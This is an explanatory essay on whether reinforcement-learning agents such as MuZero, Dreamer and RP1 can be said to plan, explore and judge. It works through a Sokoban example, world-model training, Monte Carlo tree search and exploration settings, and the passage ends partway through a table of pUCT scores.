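# Do reinforcement-learning and planning systems really plan, explore and judge?

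## The question, and what the three words ordinarily require

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring it reward, a number that its designers attach to good and bad results. Some of these systems also learn a model of their surroundings and use it to simulate the results of different actions before taking one. Researchers describe these systems in words borrowed from human life, saying that they plan, explore, and judge one position better than another. One of these words may apply to a system when the others don't, so each word needs its own test.

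The diagram shows a position from Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game of the early 1980s in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked storage squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square beyond is free. `#` is wall, `@` is the player, `$` is the box and the dot is the storage square, or target.

```
########
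#      #
#      #
# @$ #.#
#   ####
########
```

The player could push the box right immediately, which would bring it one square closer to the target but lose the game. The box would then have walls to its right and below it, and because the player can push but not pull, the player could never move it again. *PACE* (2026), a paper on when a system should commit to a long sequence of actions, calls this an unrecoverable deadlock and contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can undo any mistake.

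The solution first moves the box further from the target. The player walks round to the square below the box and pushes it up one row. The player then goes back to the box's left side, pushes it three squares along the open row, moves above it and pushes it down onto the target. The solution takes eleven moves, five of them pushes.

Suppose a player starts on this route. They planned it if they traced it in their head beforehand, but not if they were remembering the level from yesterday or following a habit of always getting below a box when there is a wall to the right. Or suppose the player pushes the box into the corner. A newcomer who does this to find out whether boxes can be moved out of corners is exploring, while a player who does it carelessly is not. An experienced player who glances at the cornered box and says the level can no longer be solved may have judged the position, or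 may just have applied a rule that Sokoban players learn early.

Researchers like the game for these reasons. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that irreversible mistakes force a human player to think ahead, and they expected artificial players to benefit from simulation in the same way. They also ruled out memory of particular puzzles as an explanation of success, though learned rules of thumb are much harder to rule out. Their program generated a new level for every game, and fewer than 0.7% of 40 million levels were repeats.

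### The basic terms of reinforcement learning

In this field, an agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and is trained on the results. The word alone does not imply a mind. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent on eight-by-eight Sokoban boards with four boxes. At each step, the agent receives a list of what is on every square: wall, empty floor, box, player, empty target, box on a target, or player on a target. It can then move in one of four directions or stand still. It receives a reward of −0.01 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 when all the boxes are in place. An episode is one attempt at one level, and it ends when the level is solved or after roughly 115 to 120 steps.

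Training aims at the total of the rewards still to come, which researchers call the return. They usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

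Bush and colleagues set γ at 0.97. If we apply their rewards to the one-box position above, the eleven-move solution earns a return of about 8.0. A player that pushes the box into the corner receives −0.01 a step until time runs out, for a return of about −0.32. But both players receive the same −0.01 on the first step. The corner push only reduces later rewards, so an agent needs some way to take those into account when it chooses its current move.

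A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in a situation. A value function is a learned estimate of the return the agent can expect from a situation if it keeps following its policy. A good value function would give about 8 for the position in the diagram, provided the policy goes on to solve the level, and a little below zero for the same board with the box in the corner.

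An agent can learn such estimates without ever looking ahead. The formula for the return implies that Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁: the return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next situation. So after each real step the training procedure can compare its old estimate with the reward that arrived plus the estimate for the new situation, and correct the old one by a fraction η of the difference:

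V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the old situation and s′ the new one. In the Sokoban position the last push brings 10.99, so the value of the board just before it climbs towards 10.99. The board one move earlier then climbs towards −0.01 + 0.97 × 10.99, which is 10.65, and over many games the good news travels back to the start. An agent trained in this way can come to avoid the corner because a stored number for it is low. Whatever foresight there is went into the number during training.

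*Reinforcement Learning* classes methods of this kind as model-free. Model-based methods also learn a world model, which predicts the next situation and reward if the agent takes a given action. The agent can then try actions on the model instead of in the world, which helps when real trials are slow or expensive. It may do this when choosing its next action (decision-time planning), or only during training, to improve a policy that later acts without simulating anything. "Model-free" describes how engineers built a system, not what training may have produced inside the network, which Bush and colleagues set out to investigate.

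### Working tests for the three words

People use "plan", "explore" and "judge" loosely, and each science that uses these words has narrowed them to suit its own problems. The tests below are good enough for sorting cases, but they are not settled definitions.

A system plans if it forms possible courses of action, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts as it does because of that evaluation. This is close to the test that Bush and colleagues adopted, which they compare with usage in three fields. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. Neuroscientists describe it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The usual definition in reinforcement learning also requires the agent to consult an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that the system predict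 consequences by some method. They had a reason to do so, since their own agent had no such model and would have failed by definition. But the looser wording also seems closer to everyday speech, in which we say that a friend planned a holiday without knowing what kind of model the friend used.

Everyday planning also involves commitment to a decision, which the working test does not require. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution*, a study of the human brain, gives the example of a driver who passes a sign for a roundabout. The driver works out what the symbols mean, simulates the possible manoeuvres and chooses the fifth exit, then has to hold on to that decision until the roundabout arrives, watching for errors on the way. The philosopher Michael Bratman puts this kind of commitment at the centre of his account of plans. A Sokoban player that replanned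 from scratch at each step would pass the working test without it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, denies that a language model plans merely because it writes an excellent business plan on request. The model would have to use the plan to select its own outputs in pursuit of an objective. Pulling a hand off a hot stove doesn't count as planning either, since it looks more like a reflex than like the execution of a plan. Carlsmith adds that all complex thought consists of many simple "if this, then that" steps, so finding such steps inside a system does not show that it failed to plan. To plan in the Sokoban position, then, the player must somehow represent both the corner push and the detour, predict that the push leaves the box stuck, and take the detour for that reason.

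A system explores if it tries uncertain options for what it may learn from them, and later acts differently because of what it learned. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, use restaurants to explain the underlying problem. Someone new to a city finds a favourite restaurant and must then choose each evening between a good dinner there and the chance of finding somewhere better. Random exploration adds noise to the choice, so the diner occasionally goes to a place they rate lower. Directed exploration gives extra weight to the places the diner knows least about. *Individual curiosity modulates exploration in sequential book selection* makes the same distinction for readers who buy outside their favourite genre. There, directed exploration means deliberately seeking novel or uncertain books to gain knowledge, even if that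 means giving up a familiar pleasure, whereas noise in the choice is passive.

Engineers call both kinds exploration. Only the directed kind passes the working test, which may be too strict, because behavioural studies find that people use both. Still, if a man walks into an unfamiliar restaurant because he misread the street sign, few would say he was exploring the city's food, even if he learned something from the meal.

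In Sokoban, the whole board is visible and every move has a fixed result, so a player who knows the rules has nothing left to discover about the environment. The player may still not know which sequence of moves works, but can find out by thinking, for example by following a doubtful line to see where it ends. A newcomer who does not know whether a box can be moved out of a corner is uncertain about the environment itself, and has to push a box into one and lose the level to find out. Searching inside a simulation is therefore different from trying things in the environment, and a system can do one without the other.

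Judging is the hardest of the three to define. A system judges if it assesses a particular case that no ready rule settles, responds to the considerations relevant to that case, and can tell when its own assessment is unreliable. A nurse who reads a dose off a chart is following a rule, but a surgeon who considers a frail patient's heart and wishes and decides against an operation is judging. We would think less of the surgeon's judgement if the surgeon were equally sure about every patient.

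Some experimental evidence supports including the last condition in the test. Morishita and Suzuki review studies in which people rely more on what others do when they have little confidence in their own estimate, a pattern psychologists call "copy-when-uncertain". Some participants keep to their own view however unsure they are, so the condition describes a capacity that people have to different degrees, and it would be unfair to require a machine to have it perfectly.

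By this test, refusing to push the box into the corner involves no judgement, because "Never push a box into a corner that is not a target" is a ready rule, and the conventional solver that supplied reference solutions for *PACE* includes a deadlock check. A crowded level with four boxes, where every route blocks some other route, is more likely to require judgement. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that computer scientists expect no method to be fast on every level, so a player under time pressure has to evaluate many positions without working them through. A value function does this in the sense that it returns a number for any board. But the test also requires some sign of whether that number rests on thousands of similar boards or on none, which a bare estimate of 7.9 doesn't give.

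### Function, mechanism and mind

People who argue over these words are often answering different questions. One question is about function, or what the system does, including which levels it solves and what happens when someone changes the level. Another is about mechanism, the internal processes that produce this behaviour. A third is about mind, and asks whether the system means anything by what it does or cares how things turn out. If one person says that a program obviously plans because it solves hard levels, and another replies that it obviously does not because nothing matters to it, they have not yet contradicted each other, since the first is talking about function and the second about mind.

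Psychologists met the gap between function and mechanism in animals long before anyone trained a network on Sokoban. In one kind of experiment, an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then spoils the pellets, by pairing them with illness or by letting the animal eat its fill, and offers the lever again without delivering any pellets. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026) reports that after moderate training the animals press less, so a prediction of that particular food must have guided them. After long training they may go on pressing as before, which suggests that habit has taken over, even though both groups behaved alike until the food was spoiled.

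Pereira and colleagues built a maze to separate such explanations on a larger scale. It has 36 towers in a grid, joined by removable walkways. A light marks the goal tower, and the start and goal change on every trial, so a fixed habit is of little use. A computer search selected two of the layouts so that the shortest path often leads away from the goal at first, as the solution to the Sokoban position first takes the box away from its target. In both layouts, the mice chose the shortest path well above chance on their first day. This is good evidence against habit and against simply heading towards the light, but it tells us less about what the animals compute. Pereira and colleagues also warn that other strategies can look like planning. In some earlier tasks, an animal could learn to recognise a handful of recurring set-ups and attach a habit to each.

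The two published tests for planning differ on whether a system's internal workings matter. Carlsmith requires only that a system do something close enough to choosing actions with a model of the world that we can predict its behaviour on that assumption, and sets no conditions on the algorithm. MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and searches with it, passes this test, while thermostats and forest fires fail. Carlsmith leaves open the case of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with long and flexible strategies. This standard is sensible for Carlsmith's purpose, which was to forecast what a system will do. Bush and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires plans inside the network that change what the agent does. The working test is closer to theirs, since its "because" rules out a system that behaves just as if it had compared the corner push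 with the detour but has not done so.

Neither test concerns the mind. "Reward" is the name of a number in a training procedure, and an agent can pursue it with a good plan even if nothing is at stake for the agent. It seems possible to discuss planning and exploring without considering the mind, at least at first. This is harder with judging, because some philosophers, including Brian Cantwell Smith, hold that judgement requires a commitment to how the world really is.

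## How a system learns a model of its world and simulates outcomes with it

A person who knows Sokoban can tell without touching a key that a box pushed into a corner will stay there. An artificial agent can make that prediction by simulation only if it has something to stand in for the game. Engineers can program the rules of Sokoban, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a kitchen or a road, so there the agent has to learn its stand-in from recorded experience. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write such a learned model as a probability:

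p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The model estimates how likely each possible next situation, observation and reward is, given the current situation and action.

A record of past play is a long list of observations, actions and rewards. The training procedure feeds the model part of the list, compares its prediction of the next entry with the actual entry, and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference. Because the record supplies the correct answers, training needs no human labels. After many repetitions, the model can predict the situation that follows a candidate action, then use that prediction as the starting point for predicting what follows another action. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for sequences that took place in the real environment, to distinguish them from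 rollouts.

### What the model predicts

The most literal kind of world model predicts the next image, pixel by pixel. This takes a lot of computation, and much of it goes to details that never affect a decision, such as the texture of the warehouse floor.

Many systems therefore predict a compressed state. The best-known family is Dreamer, whose third version Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, described in the journal *Nature*. One network, the encoder, turns each image into a compact code. Another carries a running memory of earlier codes and actions, and from this memory a third predicts the next code before the next image arrives. Smaller networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code and the memory. Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

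L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred is the error in the rebuilt image and in the predicted reward and end-of-episode signal. Training to reduce it makes the code keep what was in the picture. L_dyn measures the gap between the predicted code and the one the encoder then produced, and is used to improve the predictor. L_rep measures the same gap but is used to adjust the encoder, so that its codes become easier to predict. The easiest code to predict is one that never changes and carries no information, so to avoid it Hafner and colleagues switch off L_dyn and L_rep whenever the gap falls below a small threshold. Given five images of an unfamiliar maze and a list of the actions taken, the trained model predicted the next 45 frames.

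The decoder matters even though the agent never needs the rebuilt pictures to act. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier preprint on the same system, reports tests that blocked different training signals from shaping the codes. In these tests, Dreamer depended mainly on the signal from rebuilding its inputs, and less on the signals from reward and value. Other designs, such as Meta's robot model V-JEPA 2 (discussed below), drop the decoder and compare only predicted codes with actual ones.

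A third option is to predict only the rewards, values and policies needed for search, rather than images or a code that can reproduce them. Researchers call the result a value-equivalent model.

### From Dyna to MuZero

In 1991, Richard Sutton described Dyna, an early architecture for learning from simulated experience. A Dyna agent uses each real step to correct its value estimates directly, with the update rule from the previous section, and to improve its model of the environment. Between real steps, the agent draws simulated steps from the model and applies the same update to them. After one real push into the corner, the agent could therefore lower its values for many Sokoban boards that lead there without losing another level.

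Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early description of a controller with a separate "world model" module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with modern neural networks and showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations the networks generated.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by searching through future positions, but its designers had given it a perfect simulator of each game. On Atari video games, where the agent had no such simulator, learned models did worse than model-free methods, though model-free methods were far behind the best programs at chess and Go.

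The predictron, a 2017 system, learned a model that only had to be value equivalent to the real environment. This means that, starting from the same real situation, the total reward along a path through the model should match the total reward along the real path. The model's states no longer had to match real states. The predictron predicted values but did not model actions. Value prediction networks, from the same year, added actions and a simple lookahead search. MuZero then combined this kind of model with AlphaZero's much stronger search.

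### MuZero's three functions and its training

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state s⁰, an array of numbers. For Go, h takes the last eight board positions. For an Atari game, it takes the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them, and reduces them to a six by six grid with 256 numbers per cell. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The superscript is the number of simulated steps, so s⁰ represents the present and s³ represents the state after three simulated actions. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy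 p and a value v.

Once h has processed the observations, the simulation doesn't use them again. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies g five times, first to h's output and then each time to g's previous output.

The three networks train together on stored games. The training procedure picks a position from a past game, computes s⁰ with h, and then feeds g the five actions that the agent actually played next. At the start and after each of the five steps it compares the predictions with what the record holds for that moment:

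loss = Σₖ₌₀⁵ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Each l measures error. The first compares the predicted reward r with the observed reward u. Schrittwieser and colleagues left this term out for the board games, which have no rewards before the end. The last term only discourages large network weights θ.

In the second error, z is the target for the value. In board games it is the final result: −1, 0 or +1. Atari games can last half an hour, so there z adds up the next n = 10 rewards and uses an estimate ν from the stored search for everything after them:

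zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

The third error compares the network's policy p with π, the distribution over actions that MuZero's search produced when the agent reached that point in the game. The search usually improves on the network's policy, so training the network to match π gives later searches a better starting point, and those searches produce better targets.

This loss does not compare the hidden state with the board. MuZero has no decoder, and its training never checks whether a piece's position could be recovered from the hidden state. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that hidden states are "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to predicting values and policies. If two boards led to the same rewards, values and policies under every sequence of actions, the model could give them the same hidden state. In Sokoban, training would encourage the model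 to keep track of a box only indirectly, because a model that lost track of it would soon predict the wrong values.

MuZero also uses very little knowledge of the rules. It has a list of the legal moves in the actual position, but nothing blocks an illegal move inside the simulation. Instead, the networks learn to give low probability to moves that never occur in the stored games. A simulated game may continue past its end, where the networks are trained to keep predicting the same value. The model is deterministic and predicts one outcome for each action, so it cannot represent the roll of a die. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to later work.

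With this model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although only AlphaZero was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero beat the strongest earlier system, the model-free R2D2, in 42 of those games. The model was therefore accurate enough to support play at the highest level, even though it was not required to resemble the game.

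### One tree search, step by step

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of simulated futures one branch at a time. The example below uses the Sokoban position from the previous section, although Schrittwieser and colleagues did not test MuZero on Sokoban. Its numbers are illustrative and assume an agent partway through training.

The tree begins with a single node, the hidden state s⁰ for the current position. For each action leading out of a node, the search stores how often it has taken that action (N), the average value found beyond it (Q), the policy network's probability for it (P), and, after the first visit, the predicted reward and next hidden state.

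A simulation starts at s⁰ and selects an action by a score (formula in the next section) that favours high Q, high P and few visits. Suppose the first simulation selects "right", the push into the corner. The search has no stored result for this action, so it expands the tree there by calling g once, which yields a reward of −0.01 and a new hidden state. Then f estimates the value of the new state as −0.32. MuZero uses this estimate instead of playing out the rest of the game.

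The search now backs the estimate up the tree. If the simulated path is l steps long and ends in a state with value vˡ, the estimated return from step k of the path onwards is

Gᵏ = rᵏ⁺¹ + γrᵏ⁺² + … + γˡ⁻¹⁻ᵏrˡ + γˡ⁻ᵏvˡ

and for every action aᵏ along the path the search updates the average and the count:

Q(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) ← [N · Q(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) + Gᵏ] / (N + 1)

N ← N + 1

Here Q covers what comes after the action, and the action's own reward is stored separately. The first simulation takes only one step, so "right" receives Q = −0.32 and N = 1.

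The second simulation selects "down", the first move of the solution. The search expands the tree again, f returns a value of 6.0, and "down" now has Q = 6.0 and N = 1. The third simulation also selects "down". The tree already holds the resulting state, so the search looks it up and selects "right", which takes the player to the square below the box. The tree does not yet hold this new state, so the search calls g and f again. Say they return a reward of −0.01 and a value of 7.0. With γ = 0.97, the backed-up return for "down" is −0.01 + 0.97 × 7.0 = 6.78, so looking one step further raises its average to (6.0 + 6.78) / 2 = 6.39.

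Each simulation adds one new state to the tree, so a search of 800 simulations, the number MuZero used in board games, adds at most 800 imagined positions. For Atari it used 50. After the last simulation, MuZero picks a real action with probability proportional to the visit counts. If the 50 simulations had gone 41 times through "down", four through "up", three through "left" and two through "right", the agent would move down with a probability of 82%. Visit counts are more reliable than average values, because a single overestimate can give an action a high average, but the search visits an action many times only if its value stays high. After the move, MuZero receives a new observation and searches again.

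### Simulating before acting, or only during training

MuZero plans at decision time, while Dyna plans in the background. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) point out that a decision-time planner works on the current state and usually discards its estimates after choosing an action, whereas background planning often improves stored estimates for situations far from the current one. MuZero does not fit this distinction perfectly, because its search results also train its policy network, which retains some of what past simulations found.

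Alver and Precup compared decision-time planning with background planning mathematically and in small experiments. The classical form of decision-time planning did worse, but modern versions did as well or better, partly because they can still improve on the stored policy while the agent is acting.

Robots often use a form of decision-time planning called model-predictive control. The controller uses the model to predict the outcome of a sequence of actions, scores that outcome, and adjusts the sequence to improve the score. It then carries out the first action or the first few, observes the new state, and plans again. In a common version, the cross-entropy method (CEM), the controller samples many random sequences, keeps those that score best, samples new ones close to them, and repeats.

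*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied this approach to robot arms. Zidan and colleagues report that Meta's researchers first trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then on under 62 hours of robot video, from which it learned the effects of actions. The model could then plan movements for Franka arms, a common research robot, without further training on the task. It simulates outcomes at the moment of acting. The small amount of robot video was enough because the model had already learned from ordinary video how objects usually move.

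#### The Dreamer systems

Dreamer simulates a great deal in training and nothing when it acts. The third version starts from situations in its stored experience and lets its policy act inside the world model for 16 steps. It then scores each simulated situation with a blend of predicted rewards and value estimates:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

The flag c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended, and λ sets how much the score R relies on the rest of the simulation rather than on the value estimate v. At the last simulated step, R equals v. Training makes actions more likely if they led to a higher R than the value function had predicted, and less likely if they led to a lower one. Hafner and colleagues write that in the real environment, the agent selects actions from its policy "without lookahead".

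This system, using one fixed configuration, outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human play or a graded series of lessons. Each game takes place in a new random world, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Every agent the team trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. A 16-step rollout covers only a tiny part of such a search, so most of the foresight must come from the value function, which summarises the results of many short simulations and real episodes.

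Dreamer 4 trains without playing the actual game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In testing, the agent played 1,000 one-hour episodes of the actual game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on far more data, made the iron pickaxe in 11%.

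Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in only seven of 1,000 episodes, but the task takes a person around 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had managed it from recordings alone. In comparisons with versions that only imitated, simulated practice helped most with the hardest items. Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out the subtasks but did not plan their order, because a fixed list written by the researchers guided it from one item to the next during the tests.

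Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this design's larger model is accurate enough to replace real practice but takes longer to produce each simulated step. An agent that simulates only in training spends this extra time before it is deployed.

#### Learning how to plan

In all these systems, people designed the procedure that uses the model. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) also trained a network to plan with the model, in a system called RP1. RP1 starts with a plan in which every action is zero. A world model predicts the plan's end state, and a second network estimates how many steps that state would be from the goal. RP1 also computes how small changes to each action would affect this estimate. The planning network receives the plan, the estimate and these sensitivities, and outputs a revised plan. After several rounds,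 the robot carries out the final plan. Like model-predictive control, RP1 simulates outcomes while it is deciding, but it learned from experience how to revise its plans.

RP1 needed nine rollouts for each decision, against 9,000 for CEM. When a simulated robot arm had to move a cube to a nearby goal, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of trials with one of the two world models tested, and the best competing planner in 80.0%. Both figures overstate the planners' skill, because an arm that did nothing would have scored 56%. Rescaled so that doing nothing counts as zero, the scores are 83.4 and 54.5. The 1,000-fold difference in rollouts may also overstate RP1's advantage, because Sommer and Schilling took CEM's number of rollouts from earlier work and did not measure how well it would do with fewer. In computing time, RP1 was only 13 times faster than CEM when one planner ran alone, because a graphics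 processor can evaluate many of CEM's candidates at once.

The same experiments show that simulation is only as useful as the score a planner gives the outcomes. In the TwoRoom task, an agent has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. Many planners score a predicted state by its distance from the goal in the model's internal code, so a spot just across the wall can count as close. On the longer trials, with the same world model, CEM succeeded 13.3% of the time with this score and 73.0% with a learned estimate of the remaining steps. Sommer and Schilling also prove that accurate prediction does not guarantee a reliable distance score, because two models with equally perfect predictions can differ on which of two goals is nearer.

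### How errors build up over a long rollout

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so an early mistake affects all the predictions after it. If a model misplaces a Sokoban box by one square at the third step, it predicts every later step from the wrong position.

Errors can build up quickly over a simulated sequence. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all the steps will be right 95% of the time over five steps, 85% over 16 and 37% over 100. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a bound of the same form for two policies in one environment. If their choices differ by at most ε at each step, the resulting sequences differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ after T steps, which is never more than Tε. The same reasoning applies to a learned model and the environment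 it imitates. The bound describes the worst case, in which errors never cancel and every error matters.

Many errors in a learned model do not matter in practice. Alver and Precup define a class of models that may be wrong in detail but still rank policies in the right order, which is all a planner needs to choose between two policies. MuZero's training likewise penalises only errors that affect rewards, values or policies.

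Designers have found several ways to limit compounding error. Dreamer's third version simulates only 16 steps and uses its value function to estimate the rewards after that. Model-predictive control replans from a new observation before its simulation has drifted far from reality. For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues slightly corrupted the earlier frames that the model builds on, so that it would tolerate small flaws in its own output. They also changed what the network had to output at each step, because the usual choice for video models let subtle errors accumulate from frame to frame. Dreamer 4's simulations still stay consistent only over a window of 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Zidan and colleagues still list compounding error among the field's main unsolved problems.

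Optimisation makes the problem worse, since a planner looks for the actions with the best predicted results, and some of these look best only because the model is wrong. Sommer and Schilling found a clear case when they examined RP1's failures with the cube. The robot's gripper would miss the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm anyway. A better search could not have helped, because the model predicted that these plans would work. The researchers went back to Dyna's method. They ran the planner in the environment, recorded what happened, retrained the model on the recordings, and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other. Dreamer 4 never gets such corrections, but its training penalises the policy for moving too far from the human players' behaviour, which keeps it near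 situations that the model has seen.

### What usually follows, and what an action would cause

A model can predict recorded play very well and still be a poor guide to action. Oh explains the difference with Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which separates "what does seeing X tell me about Y?" from "what happens to Y if I do X?" Yu writes the second as

P(Y | H, do(A = a))

which is the probability of outcome Y, given the history H, if something sets the action to a from outside. A recording directly shows only how often Y followed a when the recorded player chose a, and players choose their actions for reasons.

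In one of Yu's examples, a demonstrator sees a coin toss that the recording leaves out, and chooses action 1 after heads and action 0 after tails. The recordings would be identical whether the outcome depended only on the action or only on the coin, because outcome 1 always follows action 1 in both cases. A model could not learn which case it is in from any number of such recordings. But if an agent that cannot see the coin takes action 1, it gets outcome 1 every time if the outcome depends on the action, and only half the time if it depends on the coin.

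This problem matters for systems that learn from people's behaviour. Agents such as MuZero mostly avoid this form of it, because they generate their own recordings and choose each action based on inputs that the recordings contain.

Minecraft models show this confusion visibly. Hafner and colleagues asked a human player to carry out 16 tasks inside several learned simulations of the game. In Oasis, an earlier model, the player placed a few blocks and the simulation soon filled in large structures that nobody had built, which Hafner and colleagues call "autocompletion". This probably happened because people who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, and the model predicted that usual result instead of the effect of the player's clicks. The player completed five of the 16 tasks in Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4. Having a person play inside a world model tests it better than judging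 the quality of its video, because the player can act differently from the recorded players.

Dreamer 4 is also designed to avoid a related error. The part of the network that predicts the future receives no information about the agent's current task. If it did, it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them, and then predict diamonds regardless of what the agent did.

To test how much action data a model needs, the researchers trained versions of Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' actions for only some of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model's predictions got 85% to 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure of image quality. In another test, the researchers supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, and the model still got 76% to 80% of the benefit in two other regions with different scenery.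 So a model can learn what the controls do in one place and apply it in another. But the researchers scored these predictions against recordings of human play, which cannot show how the model handles actions that people never take.

Experts at Sokoban seldom push boxes into corners, so a model trained on their games has little or no evidence of what happens after such a push. Yu shows how much reward a learner can lose from such a gap, using a choice between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½ and is the only action in the recordings. Action 1 gives 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. A learner that has only the recordings must behave the same way in both worlds. If it takes action 1 with probability p, its expected reward falls short of the best possible by (1 − p)/2 in the first world and by p/2 in the second, so it loses at least ¼ in one of them. A learner that copies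 the demonstrator never takes action 1 and loses ½ in the first world. Trying action 1 once reveals which world the learner is in, and it can then always choose the better action.

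## The settings that control how a search explores

Before each move, MuZero runs 50 simulations in an Atari game and 800 in a board game. A selection rule decides where each simulation goes, because using them all on whichever action looks best after the first few, or dividing them evenly among the actions, would usually waste most of them. A few numbers, some in the rule and some outside it, control how much the search explores actions other than the one that currently looks best. Engineers call them exploration hyperparameters and usually set them before training.

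### MuZero's selection rule

At each state in the tree, the search takes the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) · [√ΣN / (1 + N(a))] · [c₁ + log((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Researchers call this rule pUCT. As before, Q(a) is the average value found after action a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it (the policy prior), and N(a) is its visit count. ΣN is the total visit count for all actions at that state.

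Everything after the plus sign is a bonus, which is larger for actions with a high prior. Visiting an action increases 1 + N(a), which cuts that action's bonus, while visiting any other action increases ΣN, which raises it a little. The score of an action that the search rarely visits therefore rises slowly relative to the others.

The constant c₁ sets the weight of the bonus against Q, and c₂ controls how quickly this weight grows as a search gets longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues used c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. Because c₂ is so large, the logarithm adds only 0.04 to c₁ after 800 visits, so c₁ determines almost all of the weight in searches of MuZero's usual length.

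The same c₁ can work for many games only if their values are on the same scale. MuZero therefore subtracts the lowest Q in the tree from each Q and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest Q. After the three Sokoban simulations in the previous section, the lowest Q was −0.32 and the highest was 7.0. On the new scale, pushing the box into the corner gets 0 and moving down gets 0.92. Without this step, the gap of 6.71 between them would have outweighed the bonus.

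### One choice at three settings

Suppose a search has made 16 visits from one state, divided among three actions. The square root of 16 is 4, and the logarithm adds less than 0.001 to c₁. The table gives each action's bonus before the search multiplies it by c₁, and its total score at three settings of c₁.

| Action | Q | P | N | P × 4 / (1 + N) | Score, c₁ = 0.25 | Score, c₁ = 1.25 | Score, c₁ = 4 |
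|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 × 4/13 = 0.154 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.300 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.90 |

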